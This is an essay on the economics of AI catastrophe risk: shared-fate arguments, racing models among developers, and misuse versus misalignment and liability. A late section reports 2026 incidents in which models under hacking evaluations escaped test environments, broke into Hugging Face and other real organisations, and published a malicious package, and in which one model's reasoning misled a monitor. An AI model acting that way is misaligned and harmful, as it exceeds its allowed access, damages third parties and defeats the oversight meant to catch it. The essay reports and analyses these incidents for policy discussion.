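Here e is the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1 percent, d is the chance of extinction, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for e, 1 percent for d and 180 for v, the right side is 0.018, so about 1.8 percent of GDP should go to safety.

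Jones's main case is more favourable to spending. He assumes that money could remove up to half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best share is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. Since nobody knows the right figures, he also ran 10 million simulations in which the risk ranged from zero to 2 percent and the other main numbers varied too. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was best in 65.1 percent of the simulations, and the best share averaged 8.1 percent. Spending nothing was best in 33.1 percent, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it.

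None of this requires anyone to care about other people or future generations. But it supports the shared-fate argument less than it may seem to, because the person in the model decides for the whole country. When she gives up 5 percent of her income, everyone else does too, and she gets the protection that all the money buys. A company deciding alone pays the whole cost of its precaution and receives a tiny part of the benefit.

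In Jones's main case, the first dollar spent on safety buys about $3 of protection, by his approximation. At $10 million each, the lives of roughly 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The developer's shares and the lives of its staff are worth about $2 trillion in the earlier example, or 0.06 percent of that. The developer therefore gets about a fifth of a cent of the $3 of protection that its first dollar buys. Jones concludes that the actions of AI companies involve "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

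### Small risks, large careers

People who care about humanity might still take the gamble. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, explains why in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In one of her examples, a customer can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer thinks that relying on such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, and cares a lot about this. But one purchase makes so little difference that the customer won't pay an extra $9,900 to avoid it.

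Grace's second example is closer to a developer's decision. Someone must choose whether to release the largest model yet or try to cancel the project. They believe that models will become deadly at some size but see only a 1 percent chance that this one is the deadly one. Cancelling would severely damage their career. Suppose they care ten times as much about humanity's future as about their career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future then matters to them as much as losing a tenth of their career, so they would release the model if cancelling would do more damage than that. At a 50 percent chance, the danger would matter as much as losing five careers, and they would cancel.

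Grace also argues that people accept the danger more easily when it is far in the future. In many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it, and people commonly care less about future strangers than about their present selves. A 60-year-old executive might not expect to be alive by then. This argument has weakened since 2022, at least for people who share Hubinger's view, because his estimate covers the next ten years and most of his colleagues would expect to live much longer than that.

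Her point about small risks has held up better. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent covers all AI, including other companies' models. Releasing one model, or testing it for a month less, adds only part of that risk. Someone could believe that AI is quite likely to kill everyone and still judge, perhaps correctly, that today's decision adds only a tenth of a percentage point.

### The hope of a longer life

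Advanced AI might also save the lives of the people who build it. If it could cure cancer or slow ageing, a selfish person who wants to live has reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

In a 2024 model, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If it shrinks slowly, they might accept a risk as high as one in three. If it shrinks quickly, which is also a common assumption in economics, they should accept only a small risk, even in return for infinite wealth, because more money would add little to a life that is already comfortable.

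People might accept a greater risk of extinction if AI also lowers death rates, a result Jones calls surprising. Extra years of life are the same kind of thing as the years at stake, and they don't lose their appeal as quickly as extra money. If AI doubled lifespans, even people with cautious preferences might accept a risk above 10 percent.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this idea further. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about AI risk for decades, compares creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Without it, he supposes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

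(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. A developer is more likely choosing between now and next year, and Bostrom models that choice too. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime and miss the benefits. He assumes everyone has a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before the launch. On that assumption, a person who wants the longest possible life should not wait a year even to eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction, because they are more likely to die during that year.

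That makes short delays look more dangerous than they are. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. Over a single year, his model therefore exaggerates the danger of waiting about threefold. For a healthy 35-year-old engineer, the danger is only a small fraction of 1 percent, so she should gladly wait a year to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are secure and satisfied. By that standard, the well-paid young staff of an AI company should be more willing than most people to wait.

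The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. It is usually later for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and earlier if the quality of life would improve greatly. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, while researchers study the finished system. So his argument doesn't justify a selfish developer releasing a dangerous model as soon as it is ready.

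Most people also want things besides a long life. In replies to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an online version of his paper, Bostrom agreed that wanting one's children to have happy lives is a reason to wait, though wanting the same for one's parents is a reason to hurry. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects the paper's conclusion outright and calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more eager to speed up than most AI researchers.

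*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and its author expects selfish people who value their own survival to accept even more. Spreading better safety techniques may therefore not always make extinction less likely. A selfish developer that would have held back at a 60 percent risk might go ahead once better techniques had cut it to 20 percent.

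### When fear would be enough

The argument from shared fate is most convincing when disaster is nearly certain and close. Almost nobody would release a model they were sure would kill them and their families next week. No salary could make up for it, and they would have no long life to hope for. In Grace's example, the danger would outweigh the career many times over, and the formula p/(1 − p) gives the same result for shareholders.

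| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Rise in company value that would offset the risk for shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.1% |
| 1% | 80 million | 1% |
| 10% | 800 million | 11% |
| 50% | 4 billion | 100% |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 900% |
| 99% | 7.9 billion | 9,900% |

If the risk of catastrophe were 90 percent, the company would have to become ten times as valuable for its owners to take the risk. Hardly any product could achieve that, so even the greediest owners would stop. If the risk were 1 percent, they would go ahead for a gain that a good week on the stock market might bring, although the expected deaths would be roughly as many as in the Second World War.

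Fear also depends on what the developer believes, and nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a new model is. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe, while others in the field put it far higher or close to zero. Someone whose fortune depends on the next release has a motive to believe the lower numbers. If a model were 90 percent likely to kill everyone but its developer put the risk at 2 percent, the owners would release it for a gain of just over 2 percent.

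## Why a race weakens the fear of a common disaster

A developer that holds back because its own people might die is no safer if a rival builds the same dangerous system instead. The argument from shared fate assumes that a developer lowers the risk by holding back, and competition can make that assumption false.

### Two developers and one prize

In a simple model, two developers race to build the first superintelligence, and each chooses to be fast or careful. Winning the race is worth V to a developer, and being alive afterwards is worth L. A fast winner's system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, compared with 1 percent for a careful winner's. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and two developers that make the same choice are equally likely to win. The table shows the average value of each choice to one developer.

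| | The rival is fast | The rival is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Be fast | 0.9(V/2 + L) | 0.9(V + L) |
| Be careful | 0.9L | 0.99(V/2 + L) |

If its rival goes fast, a careful developer loses the race and still faces a 10 percent chance of death from the rival's system. Going fast is worth 0.45V more than being careful, where V is the value of the prize. The value of survival, L, doesn't affect the choice because it adds 0.9L to both options. So even a developer that values survival a million times as much as the prize should go fast.

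Against a careful rival, going fast turns an even chance of the prize into a certainty, but it also raises the risk of death from 1 percent to 10 percent. Care is the better choice only if

L > 4.5V

An employee who values her life at $50 million would therefore prefer care if winning would bring her less than about $11 million. A founder who stood to gain $20 billion would prefer care only if he valued his life at more than $90 billion.

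The condition would be hard for a whole company to meet. On the earlier assumptions, the developer's shares and the lives of its staff are together worth about $2 trillion, so the company would choose care only if the prize were worth less than about $440 billion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A prize worth 1.5 percent of that would make speed the better choice, even against a careful rival.

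If L is less than 4.5V, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast, whatever the other does, but both would rather both be careful than both go fast. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies and quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

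If L is more than 4.5V, there are two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both are fast. In either case, neither developer gains by changing pace alone. A strong fear of death can therefore keep two careful developers careful, but it can't get two fast ones to slow down.

Which outcome they reach depends on trust. A developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability q should be careful itself only if

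q > 10V/(2L + V)

If survival is worth five times the prize, a developer must be at least 91 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it has reason to do the same. At ten times the prize, 48 percent is enough, and at a hundred times, 5 percent. Outside inspection of both companies could give them that confidence. But if survival is worth less than 4.5 times the prize, even complete confidence isn't enough, and the developers would need an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

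The claim that restraint achieves nothing against a fast rival also assumes that only the winner is dangerous. If both developers release their systems and either system could independently cause the disaster, the chance of disaster is 19 percent when both developers are fast. It falls to about 11 percent when one is careful, so care is worthwhile even against a fast rival if L is more than 5V. This version is closer to the present, when several companies sell powerful models at once. The original version fits better if the first superintelligence would determine the outcome for everyone.

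### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older and more general model that allows any number of teams and any level of safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

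A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity, e, does not require hatred. In the two-developer game, winning is worth V + L and losing is worth L, so e is V/(V + L). The threshold of L = 4.5V corresponds to an e of about 0.18. Political fears can push e higher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction has an e close to 1, however much they want to live.

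The model's surprising result concerns information. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when

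s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity and more teams both mean less safety.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest team leads the second by D. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning is therefore worth at most s − D to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team gives up if s is no higher than D/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of exactly D/e, which is very low when its lead is very small.

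The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1, including for a middle case in which each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.18 | 0% | 44% | 17% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.18 | 0% | 52% | 36% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
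| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model assumes that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so its results are not forecasts, but they illustrate how a team's knowledge of its position affects the risks it takes. A team that doesn't know where it stands has reason to be careful, because it may be well ahead and would then be risking a disaster in a race it was going to win anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

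AI companies advertise their models' test scores, so they are probably closest to the last column. Secrecy about capabilities might make them safer but would also make trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues point out. By contrast, knowing about each other's precautions lets both sides be careful in the two-developer game.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case the danger falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, share technology or agree on common aims.

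### When the runner-up gambles

Armstrong and colleagues' race is over in a single move. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two rival countries that unfolds over time. Each country gradually learns more about a technology and decides when to use it. It can use either the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. Using the powerful version improves a country's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both countries. A country that masters the technology completely can use it safely.

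In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A country that is somewhat behind and badly wants to win may gamble on a system it barely understands, because it has little other chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a system it understood better. But a country that is hopelessly behind, or doesn't much mind losing, waits. The danger is therefore often lowest when the runner-up has no real chance, and it rises as the runner-up becomes good enough to win with a system it understands poorly.

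Better safety techniques can also increase the risk of disaster. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a country tries it, both countries can settle on not using it until they have mastered the technology. Below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have. Research that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, though further improvements would then help. When enmity is higher, countries accept more danger anyway, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

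The leader may also hurry to finish the race before a reckless runner-up causes a disaster. This reverses the argument from shared fate, because the fear of death becomes a reason for speed. Suppose that in the two-developer game a fast rival brings a 20 percent chance of disaster instead of 10 percent. A developer that stays careful leaves the race to the rival and faces the full 20 percent. If it goes fast, it wins half the time and the average risk falls to 15 percent, so it should hurry even if the prize is worth nothing.

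Both developers can believe this about each other, and each then races thinking it is making the world safer. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that competitors will feel pressure to follow, for instance because good researchers prefer to work for a responsible company. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but his argument about authoritarian states is close to these developers' reasoning.

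### The most optimistic developer moves first

Developers differ in their estimates of how dangerous their systems are, although the argument so far has assumed that they agree. This disagreement exposes them to the same winner's curse as competing insurers. The developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous model first.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Each developer's estimate of that risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 20 percent, so a single developer is right on average. If five developers make independent estimates, the lowest averages 3.3 percent. If each would release the model at any estimate below 4 percent, a single developer has a 20 percent chance of going ahead, while the chance that at least one of five does is 67 percent. One developer with a low estimate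 can therefore expose everyone to the risk, even if the other four are frightened enough to hold back.

A sensible developer could correct for this by taking its rivals' hesitation as evidence. If four competent companies could have released such a model and chose not to, the fifth should suspect that it has underestimated the danger. But outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is holding back or just isn't ready, and a developer that makes the correction may lose to one that doesn't. The problem is milder if the companies rely on the same tests, because their estimates then rise and fall together and the five behave more like one company, though they could still all be wrong.

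The estimates may become less reliable as models improve. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The less reliable the estimates are, the further the lowest one is likely to be from the truth.

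### What Anthropic told investors about the race

Anthropic's business plan depends on pursuing the best models, and the company admits in its prospectus that this pursuit could conflict with its safety practices. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, Anthropic could not stop this research, which is among the most dangerous kinds, and stay in the race.

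Anthropic's debts and contracts also make it expensive to slow down. Mills reports that some of its computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and put its access to computing at risk. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments could lose the business it already has, whereas a careful loser in the two-developer game only misses the prize. The company therefore has even more reason to be fast.

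Anthropic has responded that the industry must slow down together. In June 2026 it argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). A credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to taking only the first of three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October prospectus, which said that Anthropic would accept the evaluators but that the rest had to apply to the whole industry.

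This is a convenient position for a company that would rather not slow down, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. But it also follows from the two-developer game, in which one developer's restraint is wasted if its rival is fast. The evaluators could give each company grounds to believe that the others are being careful. According to Karpf, Elon Musk, like Altman, responded favourably to the proposal. But a company can praise the proposal without slowing down, so praise shouldn't make its rivals much more confident that it will be careful.

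US competition law makes it harder for AI developers to agree to pause work. According to a legal analysis on Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk under the ban on agreements that restrain trade, because it hasn't agreed to anything. The risk grows as companies make firmer commitments to one another. The analysis discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. Such a scheme is most useful, but also most exposed to a lawsuit, when companies can rely on each other to follow it.

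Governments could remove this obstacle by permitting the agreement or imposing the limits themselves. Joint liability would also give each developer a stake in how careful its rivals are. But in the July letter quoted by Fortune (2026), employees of the leading developers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean or how to put it into effect.

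### Can the leader afford to be careful?

A developer far enough ahead doesn't need an agreement. In the fully informed version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader chooses complete safety once its lead D is at least as large as e. Strong shared fate makes e small, so a modest lead is enough. A company nine months ahead of its nearest rival could wait the six months Weil wanted in his example and still finish first.

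Anthropic has since tested this possibility on a small scale. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that on November 30 the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. These steps went further than the prospectus had suggested a month earlier, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would make Anthropic lose the race, though they might react differently to a six-month one.

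But a company has to race to gain a large lead. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, even though it also gives a company more influence over its competitors' safety practices. A careful leader also doesn't stop a capable runner-up from taking risks, so in Stafford and colleagues' model a moderate lead can be more dangerous than none.

People also disagree about how long a lead would have to be. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. Both claims could be true, because a large reduction could still leave the risk far too high.

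Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the US resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The US would use up its lead by moving cautiously, and nobody knows how many extra months that would give it.

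## Misuse and misalignment compared

Fear of a misaligned superintelligence could restrain its developers, at least when no rival is close behind. They have less to fear from a terrorist who uses their model to attack a city on another continent. This difference might suggest that developers would suffer more of the harm from misalignment than from misuse, and so need less outside pressure to prevent misalignment.

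A misaligned system may well harm its own developer first. In July 2026, several models whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They first moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's own research network until they found one with internet access (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also had no criminal to blame, whereas a developer whose model is used in a terrorist attack can blame the terrorist.

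### What customers pay for

Customers give developers another reason to work on alignment. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that a system that does what its developer intends is more useful, so people will pay more for it. Some safety work therefore pays for itself. For example, rewarding models for answers that people rate highly, a common training method, has made them better at summarizing text and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

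But a model that is useful to its customers can still endanger other people. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible, and then to refuse dangerous requests. Guest and colleagues quote a tester of the early version who pretended to be an anti-AI radical. The model suggested assassinating leaders in AI and named them. An honest customer would have found that version useful, and the later training mainly protected other people.

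Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is considering two measures. One makes its agents more reliable and adds $700 million a year to profits. The other is a filter that blocks advice on bioweapons but also turns away some honest biologists, and it costs $700 million a year. Each would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. As before, that reduction is worth $40 billion a year to society but only $600 million to a developer that can lose at most $150 billion. The developer would make its agents more reliable for the profits alone, but it would reject the filter because it would be $100 million a year worse off.

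Safeguards against misuse have some commercial value. A company whose model helps a murderer can expect bad publicity and lawsuits like the one the Florida Department of Legal Affairs brought against OpenAI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a dedicated team that investigates misuse of the company's models. Few customers would notice if that team disappeared, so Anthropic must have other reasons to pay for it.

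Some developers go further and make their product worse. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. People who test their own networks for weaknesses might therefore prefer a rival's model.

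Moonshot had a practical reason to do this during training. It publishes its models for anyone to download, so it can't monitor how people use them. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) explains that users can sometimes strip the safeguards from such models. It is harder to add knowledge that a model never acquired. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure governments, since the industry worried in July that the US would ban downloadable models.

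Moonshot's sacrifice was fairly small. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the company gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking than the last one. A company that bore the full cost of cyberattacks might have given up more.

### What developers can see

The best argument that developers will handle misuse better than misalignment is that misuse is easier to detect. A criminal who uses a model on the developer's computers leaves behind account details, payment details and a record of his requests. The developer can ban him and block similar requests. Police and intelligence agencies have decades of experience with hackers and terrorists, and a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials without attracting their attention.

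Policing makes misuse less harmful, but it doesn't move the cost to the developer. Taxpayers fund the police, and businesses buy their own defences against hackers. Policing affects the developer's incentives mainly indirectly, because an investigation may reveal which model the criminal used, and victims can't sue the developer without knowing that.

Dangerous misalignment can go unnoticed for a long time. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had also broken into real organizations during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims the company had reached had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face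 breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

Looking at a model's reasoning does not always help. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic ran a monitoring system on the record of the case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers questioning it said that no outside observer would see the answer.

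Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. A system that did try would be much harder to catch, and if it were powerful enough, the developer might discover the problem too late for anyone to stop it. With misuse, the developer usually has time to ban the user and repair the safeguard, unless the model is downloadable, in which case the developer can hardly ever take it back.

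The commercial argument for alignment is strongest for failures that customers notice. It barely applies to a failure that appears once in millions of tasks, or only when a system has a real chance of escaping human control.

### The staff's share of the victims

The argument from shared fate also seems stronger for misalignment than for misuse, because misalignment gives a developer's staff more to fear, but they would make up the same share of the deaths in either case. A takeover by a rogue AI could kill everyone, including the staff, while a pandemic engineered by terrorists might kill 1 percent of humanity.

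Suppose the developer has 5,000 staff, and a disaster kills a fraction f of the world's eight billion people at random. On average it kills 5,000 × f of the staff, so their share of the dead is

(5,000 × f) / (8,000,000,000 × f) = 0.000000625

or about six in ten million. The fraction f cancels out. A pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity would kill about 50 of the staff and 80 million people in all. A takeover that killed everyone would kill all 5,000 staff and eight billion people. Both numbers are a hundred times larger.

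The size of the staff's own loss still affects which precautions they would pay for. If they value their lives at $50 million each, they would pay up to $2.5 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of the takeover, but only $25 million to remove a 1 percent chance of the pandemic. They would therefore buy a precaution that costs $1 billion if it removed that chance of the takeover, but not if it removed that chance of the pandemic. At an average of $1 million a life, these reductions in risk are worth $80 trillion and $800 billion to the world. In both cases, the staff would pay at most 1/32,000 of what the reduction is worth to the world.

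In a real disaster, some people are more likely to die than others. AI researchers could work from home during a pandemic and might get a vaccine early. If they were half as likely to die as other people, their share of the deaths would fall to about three in ten million. A rogue system, by contrast, might first attack the people who could switch it off. If researchers were a hundred times as likely to die as anyone else, their share would rise to about six in 100,000, which is still tiny. If everyone dies, their share of the deaths is exactly their share of the population, six in ten million.

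An attack confined to a distant country is the clearest exception. If the developer has no staff there, their share is zero.

### The break-ins of 2026

The 2026 break-ins are a real case of rogue agents damaging companies. The harm was small enough that a developer could easily pay for all of it, so liability should work best in cases like this.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym and had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They used stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get into its systems, and took the answers from its main database. They also got into four accounts on other services.

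Anthropic's models were looking for a "flag" that testers had hidden on another machine. They had been told they had no internet access, but an error in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and took passwords and customer data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

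As compensation of a sort, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's users build better cyber defences, so the figure is not an estimate of the damage. Constantin (2026) reported on July 27, in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand.

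Four days later, Delangue told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took him to be hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading developer in court. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever provided the computing power. In its account of the incident, OpenAI mentions a joint investigation and access to its models for defensive work, but no payment. Anthropic, in its account, mentions help with repairs but no payment.

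Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner, and that relationship may have discouraged a lawsuit as much as the cost of lawyers did. Companies that work with a developer have something to lose by suing it. Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed the break-in and could hardly have claimed for it until Anthropic told them, which exposed the company to possible claims.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest group, sued OpenAI in California on September 29 over the Hugging Face hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI's "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is an unfair business practice, and that responding to the incident diverted the group's own work and resources. It is asking for a court order against further unauthorized access, so a win would not compensate Hugging Face, though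 it might change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

OpenAI did bear some costs itself. Forlini (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that OpenAI used three million hours of specialized chip time to find out what had happened. Experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million. Some of that may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model involved and accepted slower research while it tightened security.

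Damage to OpenAI's reputation could be far more expensive. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Forlini expects its handling of the incident to affect the price. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1 percent fall would cost the owners $10 billion, more than a thousand times the likely cost of the investigation. But investors react to what they hear about, and may care less about the harm than about the headlines. If Anthropic had never searched its records, its four incidents would probably have cost it nothing.

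Developers may also be able to blame others for harm caused by misalignment. A contractor, Irregular, built the environment for the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anyone harmed by that test could have blamed a government institute as well as Anthropic. A contractor or an institute is still easier to find and sue than a terrorist who misuses a model.

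Safeguards against criminals can also stop rogue agents. Anthropic later tested the filters that block hacking requests in one of its released models, and found that they would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The developers had switched such filters off to measure what the models could do. If a developer pays for good filters against misuse and leaves them on, it therefore also gets some protection against misalignment.

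### From a distant attack to a takeover

Suppose a militia uses a model's advice to release nerve gas in a country where the developer has no staff, and kills 10,000 people. At an average of $1 million a life, the harm is $10 billion. A developer with $150 billion could pay that, but the victims might not be able to force it to. A US judge could decide that the case belongs in the courts of the country where the attack happened.

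A US judge did this after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. Union Carbide, which owned just over half of the company that ran the plant, settled in India for $470 million in 1989, or about $1.2 billion in today's money. The Indian government has counted more than 5,000 deaths, so the settlement came to less than $240,000 per death, even if none of it went to the many people injured. At that rate, the developer would pay at most $2.4 billion for the nerve gas attack, about a quarter of the harm. It would probably pay less, because it could blame the militia.

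If terrorists used a model to engineer a pandemic that killed 80 million people, courts would probably still work, but the amount the developer paid would be limited mainly by what it owns. Assets of $150 billion would cover less than $1,900 per death. Claimants would also have to find out which model the terrorists had used, which may be impossible if the terrorists downloaded it and ran it on their own computers.

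An AI takeover that killed everyone would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or pay damages. If a takeover left survivors, their chance of compensation would be hardly better, because a system that had taken control from governments would have no reason to obey a court.

| Case | Victims | Possible defendants | What victims could collect | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve gas attack in a distant country | 10,000 people, none of them staff | The militia and the developer | Perhaps $2.4 billion of $10 billion | The award and some reputation |
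| Engineered pandemic | 80 million people, including about 50 staff | The terrorists and the developer | About $150 billion of $80 trillion | Possibly the whole company |
| Rogue agent that damages companies | A few companies and their customers | The developer and perhaps a contractor | Everything, if they notice and sue | The cost of cleaning up and some reputation |
| Takeover | Everyone, including all 5,000 staff | Nobody | Nothing | The company and every life in it |

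If the takeover happens, the owners of a $1.75 trillion company lose all of it, and the staff lose lives they value at $250 billion. Together they lose $2 trillion out of a total of $8,000 trillion, or 0.025 percent. If the pandemic ruins the company, the owners lose the same $1.75 trillion, but the total harm is only $80 trillion, so they bear about 2.2 percent of it. That is nearly ninety times the share the owners and staff bear in the takeover.

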